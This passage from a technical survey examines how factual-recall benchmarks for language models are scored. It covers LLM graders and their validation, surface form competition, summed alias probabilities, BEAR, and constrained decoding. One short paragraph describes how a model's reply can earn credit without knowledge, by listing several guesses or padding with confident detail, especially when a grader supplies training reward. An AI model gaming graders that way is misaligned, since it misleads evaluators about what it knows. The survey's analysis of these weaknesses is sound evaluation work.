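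Another new rule makes the grader ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. This suits a test of single facts, because a false aside doesn't show that the model lacks the fact being tested. But the score is a poor measure of how often everything in a model's reply is true.

Other recent grading prompts use different criteria. *Cortex* (2026) has its grader reject a reply that adds a false claim, so a right name followed by a wrong date could fail under its prompt but pass under SimpleQA Verified. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any reply that matches, implies or covers the reference answer. The reply "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" arguably covers the reference answer "Malia and Sasha", but both versions of SimpleQA mark it incorrect.

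*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuses SimpleQA's prompt for NQ-Open, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. It supplies only one reference answer per question, on the assumption that the grader can infer equivalent ones. That works for aliases but not for questions with several different answers. The NQ-Open key for strict nature reserves in the Philippines lists six locations, and a grader given one of them can't infer the other five from its meaning. The study also counts a question as not attempted if the grader fails to return a usable verdict, so some grader failures are recorded as if the model had declined to answer.

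Careful question writing can prevent some grading disputes. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, and Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer.

Scores reported for the same test may come from different scoring methods. The technical report on DeepSeek-V4 reports 55.2 per cent for its larger model on SimpleQA Verified under exact match. Haas and colleagues report an F-score of 55.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro under their grader. Because the scoring differs, these similar figures don't show that the models know about the same amount.

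### Rules first, then a grader

A scorer can also combine the two methods, using exact match for plain cases and a grader for the rest. *KnowledgeBerg* does this for questions that ask for a complete list, such as the parts of the digestive tract. The procedure is:

1. A program splits the reply and the answer key into items and removes duplicates.
2. It standardises character codes, spaces and capitals, and trims punctuation from the end of each item.
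3. It matches all items that are now identical.
4. A grader, Qwen3-30B, sees the unmatched items from the reply along with the answer key, and decides for each one whether it is equivalent to anything in the key. If unsure, it must answer no.
5. The program pairs items one to one, so that no item in the key counts twice.

The final score is F1, with each pair counting as one correct item.

The pairing step could count a repeated answer twice, because the grader's output shows whether an item matches something in the key but not which item it matches. Suppose the key has "Netherlands" and "Belgium", and the model lists "Netherlands" and "Holland". The program matches "Netherlands", and the grader may correctly find that "Holland" is equivalent to something in the key. The program could then pair "Holland" with "Belgium", the only item left, and give the model full marks. Asking the grader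 to name the matching item would prevent this.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, pair the items in the reply with those in the key before grading them. Their program measures the word overlap between every item in the reply and every item in the key, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, judges each pair separately, using instructions based on SimpleQA's. This takes about $n$ judgments for a list of $n$ items instead of $n^2$, and avoids grading the whole list at once, which they found agreed poorly with human marks. In their check, word overlap paired the items correctly 99.7 per cent of the time, even though aliases may have few words in common.

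For questions with one answer, the combined method accepts every exact match and sends only the failures to the grader. Let $e$ be the share of right answers that exact match accepts, and $g$ the share of the remaining right answers that the grader accepts. The combined sensitivity is

$$s = e + (1-e)\,g$$

Sensitivity is 0.93 when $e = 0.75$ and $g = 0.72$. With the same $g$, it falls to 0.77 when $e = 0.18$, the value for zero-shot InstructGPT. The gap between wordy and terse models shrinks but doesn't disappear, even if the grader does equally well on both.

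Checking for an exact match first also keeps the grader from rejecting answers that are already in the key. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, acting as a grader, rejected two such answers because they were in the middle of a list of accepted answers. Moving them to the top of the list fixed the problem.

### Errors in both directions

Kamalloo and colleagues tested three scorers on the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected: BEM, the trained classifier described earlier, and InstructGPT and GPT-4 with the short prompt. They also looked at the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Human judges had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those were long replies with claims that the judges couldn't trace to any source.

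| Scorer | Right answers still rejected, out of 493 | Unsupported answers accepted, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 217 | 18 |
| InstructGPT | 149 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 137 | 9 |

InstructGPT recovered 70 per cent of the right answers that exact match had missed, and GPT-4 recovered 72 per cent, but GPT-4 accepted far fewer unsupported answers. All three scorers handled most differences in wording and detail but did less well on list questions.

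These are old models. *On the Tip of the Tongue* used a newer grader, GPT-OSS-120B. In the hand check of 200 replies described earlier, which covered English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, agreement was 93.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 88.6 to 95.8. The grader rejected 13 right answers, for these reasons:

| Reason for the rejection | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Year given for a full date | 5 | "1776" for 4 July 1776 |
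| Right answer followed by others | 3 | "United Kingdom and Ireland" for "United Kingdom" |
| Aliases treated as jointly required | 2 | "Lonnie Donegan", where the key also listed "Anthony James Donegan" |
| Different form of the answer | 2 | "Fraternals" for "fraternal twins" |
| Rounded number | 1 | "114,000" for "114,194" |

Only four of the 13 disagreements concern names or wording. Most of the others are about how much detail a question requires, and a different marker might agree with the grader on some of them. If year-only answers count as wrong, agreement rises to 95.5 per cent. The two alias errors are more worrying, because the grader rejected right answers even though it had a list meant to help it accept them.

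Wei and colleagues' two checks of the SimpleQA grader seem to conflict. In the first, they read 300 graded replies from models, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with only two. In the second, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, though 15 of them (27 per cent) were right.

The difference may come from how often each group was right. The person was right about 96 per cent of the time, so the grader had few wrong answers to reject, and right answers rejected by mistake made up a large share of its rejections. It accepted 944 of about 959 right answers, a sensitivity of 98.4 per cent. With the same sensitivity on a model that answered 40 per cent of questions correctly, only about 1 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes. As models improve, a rejection becomes more likely to be a mistake, even if the grader stays the same.

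### Objections to language model graders

Matching "Jicheng" to "Peking" requires knowing that both are old names for Beijing. Kamalloo and colleagues chose language models as graders partly because they have stored such facts, but the automatic scorers failed on this example. Graders are likely to fail more often on the names of obscure people and places.

One remedy is to give the grader the known aliases and state clearly that any one of them is enough. There is also some evidence that gaps in a grader's knowledge don't often change a score. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran graded one model's replies to all 9,045 ListQA questions with GPT-OSS-120B and three smaller Qwen models. A smaller model presumably knows fewer aliases, but the average difference between any two graders' scores for the same reply was at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 4-billion-parameter grader ranked the replies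 in almost the same order as the largest one.

A grader may also mark a reply by what it learned in training instead of by the reference answer. This could correct errors in the reference answers, but where the grader is wrong, it would favour models that share its mistakes. Kamalloo and colleagues' results suggest that older graders mostly followed the reference answers, because they did about as badly as exact match where the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. This may no longer hold, because current models have more knowledge that could override the reference answer.

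Researchers can test whether a grader follows the reference answer even when it is false by putting false answers into a copy of the key. They then give the grader some replies that repeat the false answer and some that give the true one. A grader that follows the reference will accept the false replies and reject the true ones. For the real test, it is safer to correct the key, as Haas and colleagues did when they fixed or removed questions whose sources disagreed.

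A grader may also favour its own answers or a particular style. When InstructGPT graded its own answers, it gave the zero-shot run 77.1 per cent, while human judges gave it 71.4. It gave the few-shot run 67.8 per cent against the judges' 75.8, its largest underestimate for any of the 12 systems. Both runs came from the same model, so a simple preference for its own answers can't explain the pattern. The long, detailed style of the zero-shot answers is a likelier cause. BEM, which was not grading its own answers, also ranked the zero-shot run above the few-shot one.

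Using several graders helps show whether one has an unusual preference, but they may all make the same mistake. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that three graders agreed on 89.4 per cent of verdicts about answers. Agreement between the grader and people was lower, at 84 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same replies, but they show why agreement among models can't replace a human check.

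A grader can also change. If a company updates or withdraws a hosted model, other researchers can't reproduce the earlier verdicts. Wei and colleagues identify their grader only as ChatGPT. Haas and colleagues give a dated version of GPT-4.1 and use it to grade both the old and the new test. ListQA and *On the Tip of the Tongue* use an open-weight grader, which anyone can keep and run again. Researchers also need to keep the prompt and the code that reads the verdict. The program in *On the Tip of the Tongue* looks for a fixed closing phrase. If it finds neither that phrase nor a close variant, it takes the last "true" or "false" in the grader's text, so it could misread a verdict such as "false, not true".

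A reply can earn credit without showing that the model knows the answer. The model can list several candidates when the grading prompt accepts any reply that includes the reference answer, or guess a number when the accepted range is wide. It can also surround a claim with confident detail, which seems to be how InstructGPT's unsupported answers passed. These weaknesses matter more when a grader supplies the reward in training. A grading prompt that requires one final answer, as SimpleQA Verified's does, removes the advantage of listing guesses.

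### Validating a grader

Most studies validate a grader by reporting its agreement with human markers. In terms of the model's true accuracy $p$ and the grader's sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, this is

$$\text{agreement} = p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)$$

A grader's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Suppose that half of a model's replies are right. A grader that accepts 86 per cent of the right replies and none of the wrong ones agrees with people 93 per cent of the time, and so does one that accepts all of the right replies and 14 per cent of the wrong ones. But the first grader would put the model's accuracy at 43 per cent, and the second would put it at 57 per cent.

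Cohen's kappa, which many studies also report, doesn't solve this problem. It measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is 0.5 for both graders in the example, so kappa is 0.86 for each. Correlation has a similar weakness. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared their grader's scores with human marks on 3,313 list items and found a correlation of 0.965. A grader that halved every score would correlate perfectly with the human marks, so they also needed to report the direction of the error. They found that their grader was slightly too strict.

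High agreement can hide low sensitivity when most replies are wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the labelled sample included 100 ordinary replies, written without a cue. The grader had accepted 52, of which 51 were right, and rejected 48, of which 4 were right, so agreement was 95 per cent. But in the full test the grader accepted only about 21 per cent of replies. If the same share of rejected replies were right there, the grader missed a larger share of the right replies than it did in the sample.

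To correct for this, let $a$ be the share of replies that the grader accepts in the full test, $v$ the share of accepted replies that are right, and $w$ the share of rejected replies that are right. Then

$$p = a\,v + (1-a)\,w \qquad s = \frac{a\,v}{p}$$

With $a = 0.21$, $v = 51/52$ and $w = 4/48$, true accuracy is about 27 per cent and sensitivity is about 0.76, so this grader rejected roughly a quarter of the model's right answers. Exact match rejected about the same share for Kamalloo and colleagues' document-based systems. The estimate is rough because it depends on only four wrongly rejected replies. One more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by about four or five points.

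A useful validation starts with a sample of both accepted and rejected replies from every model in the comparison. The people who label them should not know which model wrote a reply or what the grader decided. Before they start, they need written rules on dates, lists and rounding. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, changing just the rule on year-only answers moved agreement by 2.5 points. Two people should label at least part of the sample, to show how often careful markers disagree.

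Researchers should then publish four counts for each model: right replies accepted by the grader, right replies rejected, wrong replies accepted and wrong replies rejected. Anyone can use those counts to calculate agreement, sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and to correct the score with the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use. Each model needs its own counts because a grader's errors can differ between models, or between two ways of prompting the same model. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the grader understated accuracy by an estimated 6.3 points for ordinary replies and 9.3 points for cued ones.

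## Adding up probability over synonyms, and restricting the answers a model may give

A language model grader has to interpret whatever the tested model wrote. Other methods avoid free text. Some compare the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and others let the model write only names from a fixed list, so a right answer always matches the key's spelling.

### Names that compete for probability

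A language model spreads a total probability of 1 over every string it could write. If an answer has several names, each name gets only part of that answer's probability, so a wrong answer with a single name can rank first. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option is "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because so few people write "U.S. of A."

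The direct remedy is to compare answers instead of strings. Let $x$ be the prompt and $G_k$ the set of all surface forms of answer $k$. The probability of the answer is then

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \in G_k} P(z \mid x)$$

For a name of several tokens, $P(z \mid x)$ is the product of the token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. When one name begins another, adding their products counts the longer name twice. For example, the product for "United States" already includes the probability of every reply that goes on to "United States of America". Including the probability of the marker that ends the answer in each product prevents this.

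The sum also requires a full list of names, and Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that researchers rarely have one. Gaps in alias lists therefore affect this method too.

### Merging the names in LAMA's predictions

Petroni and colleagues listed BERT-large's five highest-ranked tokens, with their log probabilities, for a random selection of LAMA's facts. Converting these values back to probabilities shows what adding them up over synonyms would do.

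| Fact | Key | First choice | Largest total after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of Pope Clement VII | pope | cardinal, 0.091 | Pope + pope, 0.156 |
| Party of Gordon Scholes | Labor | Labour, 0.273 | Labour + Labor, 0.328 |
| What an English bulldog is a subclass of | dog | dogs, 0.741 | dogs + dog, 0.832 |
| Playing position of Patrick Oboya | midfielder | centre, 0.135 | centre + center, 0.246 |

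Clement VII is a clear case of surface form competition. "Pope" has a probability of 0.082 and "pope" 0.074, so each ranks below "cardinal", but their sum, 0.156, is well above it. For Scholes and the bulldog, the right answer already ranks first under another spelling or form, so accepting that form is enough, and adding up the probabilities only increases its lead.

Even the Scholes example is open to doubt. Scholes was an Australian politician, and "Labour" is how the British party spells its name. BERT's second choice, at 0.202, was "Conservative", also a British party. BERT may have ranked the wrong country's party first, and merging the spellings would hide that.

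The case of Oboya, a footballer, shows why a scorer must merge the names of every candidate answer, including the wrong ones. If "midfield" counts as a form of "midfielder", the right answer totals 0.158. That is higher than the probability of "centre" alone, so a scorer that merged only the names in the answer key would award a point. Merging "centre" and "center" as well strengthens the wrong answer, which then leads again.

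The table of predictions has 23 facts from T-REx, and BERT-large's first choice failed to match the key on 15 of them. Treating these variants as one answer would fix three of the 15. The sample is tiny and the table shows only the top five tokens, but most of the failures would still be wrong if any synonym of the key were accepted.

### Correcting for competition without a list of names

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no synonyms. It divides the probability of each option by the probability of the same string after a short, uninformative prompt:

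$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For "The bar closed because", the short prompt is just "because". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3am", but the full prompt raises the probability of "it was 3am" by a larger factor, so the right option gets the higher corrected score. A rare name like "U.S. of A." is improbable after both prompts, so dividing one probability by the other largely cancels the effect of its rarity.

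The correction had mixed effects on multiple-choice tests. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the easier part of ARC, another science test, from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition, and tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect. They compared how probable each option made the same sentence, rather than how probable the two options were as endings. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the right answer about 55 times less probable in the original format, but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

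The overall scores are less persuasive than that example. If competition were the main problem, plain probability should do better on the reversed questions, but it did so for only four of the eight models. For the largest model, its accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent, while the correction reached 89.2 per cent on the original questions. Awkward wording in the reversed questions may explain part of this, but the correction may also help for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

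Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much competition could matter without knowing any synonyms. They add up the probability of all the listed options and call the total $M$. At most $1-M$ can belong to unlisted names. If $\hat{y}$ is the leading option and $y_2$ the runner-up, competition cannot change the model's choice when

$$1 - M < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath".

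Showing the options in the prompt, with one worked example, moved most of the probability onto those options. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But accuracy did not always rise with $M$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the rank correlation between $M$ and accuracy across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained model, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict text. Prompts that made OPT more likely to write one of the options tended to lower its accuracy.

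A higher score under a new prompt or scoring rule is therefore weak evidence that synonyms had made the original score understate the model's knowledge. The correction by division also generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models in that study, although it always helped when the prompt didn't show the options.

### A probe that adds up aliases

KaRR, a method from Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, adds up probability over names taken from Wikidata. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, it computes the probability that the model writes any listed alias of the object, such as "playwright" or "dramatist" for Shakespeare's occupation. It averages over different wordings of the question, then compares the result with what the model would write if it lacked the relation or the subject:

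$$\mathrm{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \times \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

The second ratio guards against rewarding guesses. A model that writes "playwright" as almost anyone's occupation gets little credit for writing it after "Shakespeare". The model counts as knowing the fact if the score exceeds 22. Dong and colleagues set this threshold so that the share of known facts matched human judgement on a sample of 200.

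On 410 facts, KaRR's scores for GPT-2 XL had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 with human ratings of what the model knew, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's top-one rule. The aliases don't explain all of the improvement, because a simpler method that used the same aliases and question wordings, but averaged the probabilities without comparing them to chance, reached only 0.32.

Comparisons between models look less reliable. By KaRR's measure, the original GPT, with 0.12 billion parameters, knows 9.57 per cent of the facts and Falcon 7B knows 7.97 per cent. GPT is much smaller and older, so it seems unlikely to have known more. The threshold came from GPT-2 XL's answers and may not suit models that spread their probability differently.

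### BEAR and the ranking of whole statements

BEAR, from Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, removes LAMA's restriction to one-token answers by giving the model a set of complete statements to rank. For the capital of Uganda, the procedure is:

1. Put each candidate into the same template, as in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu".
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each statement, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.
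3. Count the item as correct if the true statement has the highest total.

In the illustration, the correct answer, Kampala, scores highest at −6.2, followed by Bandar Seri Begawan at −7.1, Thimphu at −8.4 and Buenos Aires at −9.8, so the model is marked correct. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it can't lose marks for using a full sentence or an unlisted alias.

Models like BERT don't assign a probability to a whole sentence in the ordinary way, so BEAR hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the tokens' log probabilities. This lets BEAR compare BERT directly with models that write from left to right.

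Wiland and colleagues found that adding the log probabilities of a name's tokens generally gave better results than averaging them, though adding might seem unfair to long names. Averaging can inflate the score of a word whose last tokens are easy to predict from the first ones. For example, a tokenizer may split "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". After "so" and "uven", the last piece is almost certain, so it raises the average even if the word as a whole is unlikely.

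BEAR has 7,731 items covering 60 relations, with about 23 candidates per relation on average. Each item has one correct answer, and within a relation every candidate is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common object. Random choice scores 4.7 per cent, BERT-large 19.9 and Llama 2 13B 66.9. Wording still affects some models' accuracy. When the template said that a city "has the governmental seat" of a country instead of "is the capital", the smaller version of BERT became about 80 per cent less accurate on that relation, while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

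BEAR removes the need to match free text, but it doesn't remove surface form competition. Each candidate appears under one name, and a right answer with an unusual name can lose to a wrong answer with a common one. Researchers could combine BEAR with summed probability by making a statement for every alias. If $\ell(z)$ is the log-likelihood of the statement that uses name $z$, the score for candidate $k$ becomes

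$$S_k = \log \sum_{z \in G_k} e^{\ell(z)}$$

The alias lists would need to be about equally complete for all candidates. Otherwise an answer could rank first because someone had listed more of its names.

### Retrieval-Constrained Decoding

Retrieval-Constrained Decoding, from El Hamdani and colleagues, lets the model write an answer but blocks every token that would depart from a list of approved names. Each person, place or thing has exactly one name, taken from the title of its Wikipedia page, and the reference answers use the same names. The method works as follows:

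1. A program collects candidates from a database. For a question about who owns something, it takes everything that the database records as an owner of anything.
2. It stores their names in a prefix tree, in which names that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
3. The model reads the question and starts to answer. At each step, it can choose only tokens that continue a branch of the tree.
4. After a complete name, it can stop or write a separator and begin another, which allows for questions with several answers.

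The model can't answer "PSG" if the tree has only "Paris Saint-Germain FC", and it can't add an explanation. El Hamdani and colleagues tested the method on YAGO-QA, 19,137 questions drawn from a cleaned-up part of Wikidata, and scored each answer in a list separately. In a further test, they replaced the candidates for each relation with a single tree of 3,643,601 names covering all the relations. The table gives F1 in per cent.

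| Model | Free answers | Any of 3.6 million names | Only names recorded for the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |

The large tree constrains the form of the answer but gives very little help with its content. It accounts for 3.5 of the 13.7 points that the 70B model gained, and narrowing the candidates accounts for the other 10.2. The 8B model gained more from the large tree (8.3 points) than from narrowing (3.9 points).

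El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing underestimates what models know. The large-tree results support this, particularly for the 8B model, whose score rose by two-fifths even though it could still choose from millions of names. But they don't show that synonyms were responsible for the gain, because the tree also removes explanations and forces lists into a standard format. The free answers received credit only if they matched one exact name, not an alias. Having a language model grade those answers would show how many were right.

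The constraint sometimes changed the answer itself, not just its wording. Asked in the 2025 study for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model answered "Punjabi" without the constraint and "Hindi", the reference answer, with it. The constraint improved the score here, but exact match had correctly rejected the original answer.

Narrowing the list can also clear up ambiguous names without hinting at the answer. The reference answer for the original broadcaster of the series *Doom Patrol* is "DC Universe (streaming service)". A tree covering every relation could also contain "DC Universe", the fictional setting of the comics. A model that knew the broadcaster might choose the shorter title and lose the point, and a list of broadcasters would prevent this. Part of the 70B model's 10.2 points may come from avoiding such mistakes, but the published scores don't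 show how much.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. The paper notes that the 8B model under the constraint (33.0) beats the 70B model answering freely (32.3). This shows how much the method of testing matters, but not that the smaller model knows as much. Under the constraint, the 70B model leads by 6.7 points with the large tree and 13.0 with the narrow one. On KAMEL, a set of more specialised questions, exact match hid the difference between the models. Both scored 8.7 per cent when they answered freely, but the 70B model led by 32.0 to 17.6 under the constraint.

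### How a prefix tree can force a wrong answer

Blocking tokens one at a time can make a model miss the most probable name on the list. Suppose the correct answer is the United States, and a model gives "United States" a probability of 0.60, "USA" 0.30 and "United Kingdom" 0.05, but the tree contains only "USA" and "United Kingdom". The first token "United" has a probability of 0.65, so the model chooses it over "USA", and the only branch left leads to "United Kingdom". The constraint produces a wrong answer even though the model gave the correct country a total probability of 0.90. Comparing the two complete names would have selected "USA", which is six times as probable as "United Kingdom".

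*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this distortion can be. Its example is a model that finds all five-digit strings of zeros and ones equally probable, but is allowed to produce only "00000" and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Token-by-token blocking gives "00000" a probability of 1/2, because half of the model's probability goes to a first digit of 0 and only one permitted string starts that way. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general correction, which is to weight each possible token by the probability that the model would then complete a permitted answer.

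Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring every complete name when a BEAR relation has two dozen candidates, but this is impractical for millions of names. Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate the correction, though they tested it on computer code, not names. A simpler improvement for knowledge probes would be to put the aliases in the tree and convert them to the standard name afterwards. In the example, the model could then write "United States" and be marked correct.

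### Recognising an answer or recalling it

The main objection to these methods is that choosing from a list tests recognition, whereas an ordinary question tests recall. Calderon and colleagues found direct evidence that models can recognize answers they fail to recall. Models were worse at answering reverse questions, which ask for the subject of a fact, than direct ones. This gap disappeared when the same questions came with four options, so a probe that used only multiple choice would have missed the failure of recall.

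How much a list helps depends on its length and on how plausible the wrong candidates are. A tree of 3.6 million names gives almost no clue to a particular answer, so the objection is weak against the gains of 3.5 and 8.3 points. It is much stronger against the further gains from narrowing, and against BEAR, where the model chooses from about two dozen names.

A simple model of guessing shows what this could mean for BEAR. Let $k$ be the share of facts that a model knows, and suppose that for the rest it can rule out all but $m$ candidates and guesses among those. Its score is then

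$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If Llama 2 13B guesses among all 23 candidates when it doesn't know a fact, its score of 66.9 per cent implies that it knows about 65 per cent of the facts. If it can always narrow the candidates to three, it knows about 50 per cent. BERT-large's score of 19.9 per cent implies that it knows about 16 per cent if it guesses among all 23, but only about 4 per cent if it can narrow them to six. Most of BERT-large's score could therefore come from guesses based on vague associations, such as guessing that an actor with a French name spoke French.

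Better wrong candidates would reduce this problem. Someone who knows only that Uganda is in Africa can reject Thimphu and Buenos Aires, but not Nairobi, Kigali or Dodoma. A model that consistently ranks Kampala above those three has stored something specific about Uganda, even if it could not name the capital unaided. That ranking is good evidence for a study of stored facts, but the score on questions asked without candidates is more relevant to whether a model will give users the right answer.

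### Models that do not expose their probabilities

Computing exact summed probabilities requires access to the model's probability for each token. KaRR has this limitation, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and Retrieval-Constrained Decoding must also control each step of the model's text generation. Companies that offer models only through an online interface may not allow this access or control.

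Researchers can get round this by asking the same question many times, grouping the replies that mean the same thing and counting each group. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines correctness and confidence for these groups instead of for individual strings. Each group's share of the replies estimates the same sum as before, including names that nobody thought to list. But detecting a small gap between two answers takes many samples. If a closed model had BERT's probabilities for Clement VII, it would take about 225 replies for the lead of "pope" over "cardinal" to reach twice its standard error.

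Adding up probability over synonyms still requires deciding which replies mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, so "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". This brings back the risks of using a language model as a grader. If the model fails to merge two aliases, the probability stays split between them, and if it merges two different answers, their combined total can wrongly rank first.

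Nakkiran and colleagues found that these grouped probabilities were well calibrated for base models that answered directly. When such a model gave its most common answer 70 per cent of the time, that answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. Training with reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this calibration, as did reasoning before answering. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also warns that token probabilities may not be reliable estimates of correctness after such training. For most chat models, the largest group still shows which answer the model is most likely to give, but the group's probability is a poor guide to the chance that the answer is right.

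A closed model can also choose from a list of names in its prompt. El Hamdani and colleagues tried this on relations with few enough candidates to fit in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 32.5 per cent, close to the 33.0 reported for the prefix tree, but SmolLM2 1.7B reached only 4.3, compared with 14.6 for the tree. The comparison needs caution because both models' prefix-tree scores are identical to those for the full dataset, even though this test used a subset. Like a narrow tree, the list helps the model recognise the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will copy the name exactly.
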